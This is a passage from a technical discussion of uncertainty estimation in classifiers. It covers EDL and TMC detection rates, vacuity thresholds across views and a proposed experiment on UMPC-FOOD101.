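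The reply is logically sound, so the question becomes how good the ranking is. AUROC can be roughly converted into a detection rate by assuming that the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the threshold is set so that 5% of familiar inputs trigger a false alarm. EDL's AUROC of 0.743 on far ImageNet images then means detecting about 24% of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 29% for the ordinary classifier (0.779) and 36% for the deep ensemble (0.820). EDL's AUROC of 96.2% on house numbers in the study by Shen and colleagues corresponds to detecting about 81%. These are estimates, since real scores are rarely normal, but they suggest that the ranking is good enough for easy cases and poor for harder ones.

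An uncertainty ranking also has to beat ranking by largest class probability, which an ordinary classifier provides without extra computation. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the probability ranking was at least as good as EDL's for both detection and rejection. TMC's filtering experiment on SUN RGB-D did not include this comparison, so it is unclear whether rejecting the same number of images, chosen for having the lowest such probability, would have worked equally well.

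Active learning tests more directly whether uncertainty reflects missing knowledge, though it is a weaker test than it seems. The learner repeatedly chooses the unlabelled examples it is most uncertain about, receives their labels and retrains. Hofman and colleagues measured average accuracy over these rounds. On CIFAR-10, EDL reached 0.622, while an ordinary classifier that chose examples at random reached 0.794. On a dataset of handwritten letters, the figures were 0.177 and 0.934. The 0.177 suggests that the network hardly learned, as happens when evidential training stalls, so the experiment does not isolate the quality of the choices. On a synthetic tabular dataset, most methods also did better when they chose examples by total uncertainty than by epistemic uncertainty. The deep ensemble, for example, reached 0.857 with total uncertainty and 0.783 with epistemic uncertainty.

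In TMC, a good ranking within each view does not guarantee the right fused class, because the scale of the evidence also affects how much each view counts.

The right vacuity threshold also depends on the number of views. If an unfamiliar object gives every view a vacuity of 0.7, the reduced rule produces a fused vacuity between 0.34 and 0.44 with three views and between 0.12 and 0.28 with six, depending on how much the views support the same classes. A threshold set with three views would therefore miss the same object after a designer adds three more sensors. It would also raise false alarms when a sensor drops out, because the missing view no longer lowers the vacuity of familiar samples. Averaging the evidence would keep the vacuity at 0.7 for any number of views.

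Ranking inputs by vacuity is a defensible way to choose a fixed share of them for human review, provided the designer has tested the ranking on the kinds of input the system will meet and keeps the set of views constant. The ranking does not justify treating an input with a vacuity of 0.1 as safe.

### An experiment that would decide

The noise tests use several views but only corrupted inputs, while the strongest tests with unfamiliar classes use a single view. A useful experiment would test multi-view classifiers on both corrupted inputs and unfamiliar classes, and use the same view networks for every method.

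The recipe pages in UMPC-FOOD101 would suit a test of this, since their photographs and text are separate sources. Researchers could train on 80 of the 101 dishes and keep the other 21 as unfamiliar classes. They would compare TMC with an ordinary late-fusion classifier that adds up the views' class scores, an ensemble of five such classifiers, and a Gaussian process for each view. They would test each model on pages with a corrupted photograph, pages about the unseen dishes, and pages on which one view had been altered within a fixed limit to mislead it. The test should also include difficult but ordinary pages, because otherwise a detector that merely rejects hard samples would look better than it is.

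For every condition, the researchers should report the share of bad inputs caught at a 5% false alarm rate, using both the fused uncertainty and each view's uncertainty. They should also rank the ordinary classifier's inputs by energy. Hofman and colleagues found that changing only the uncertainty measure lowered a deep ensemble's AUROC from 90.1% to 79.9% on one pair of datasets, so every method should use the same set of scores where its output allows.

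Repeating the runs with half the training data and with several values of λ would separate the explanations. If evidence reflects knowledge, vacuity on the 80 known dishes should be lower with all the training data than with half, and TMC should detect unseen dishes better than the ordinary classifier's energy score does. If Shen and colleagues are right, the two scores should perform about equally, and changing λ should affect vacuity much more than doubling the data does. If the Gaussian processes do clearly better on corrupted photographs but not on unseen dishes, that would suggest that distance from the training data helps mainly with extreme inputs.
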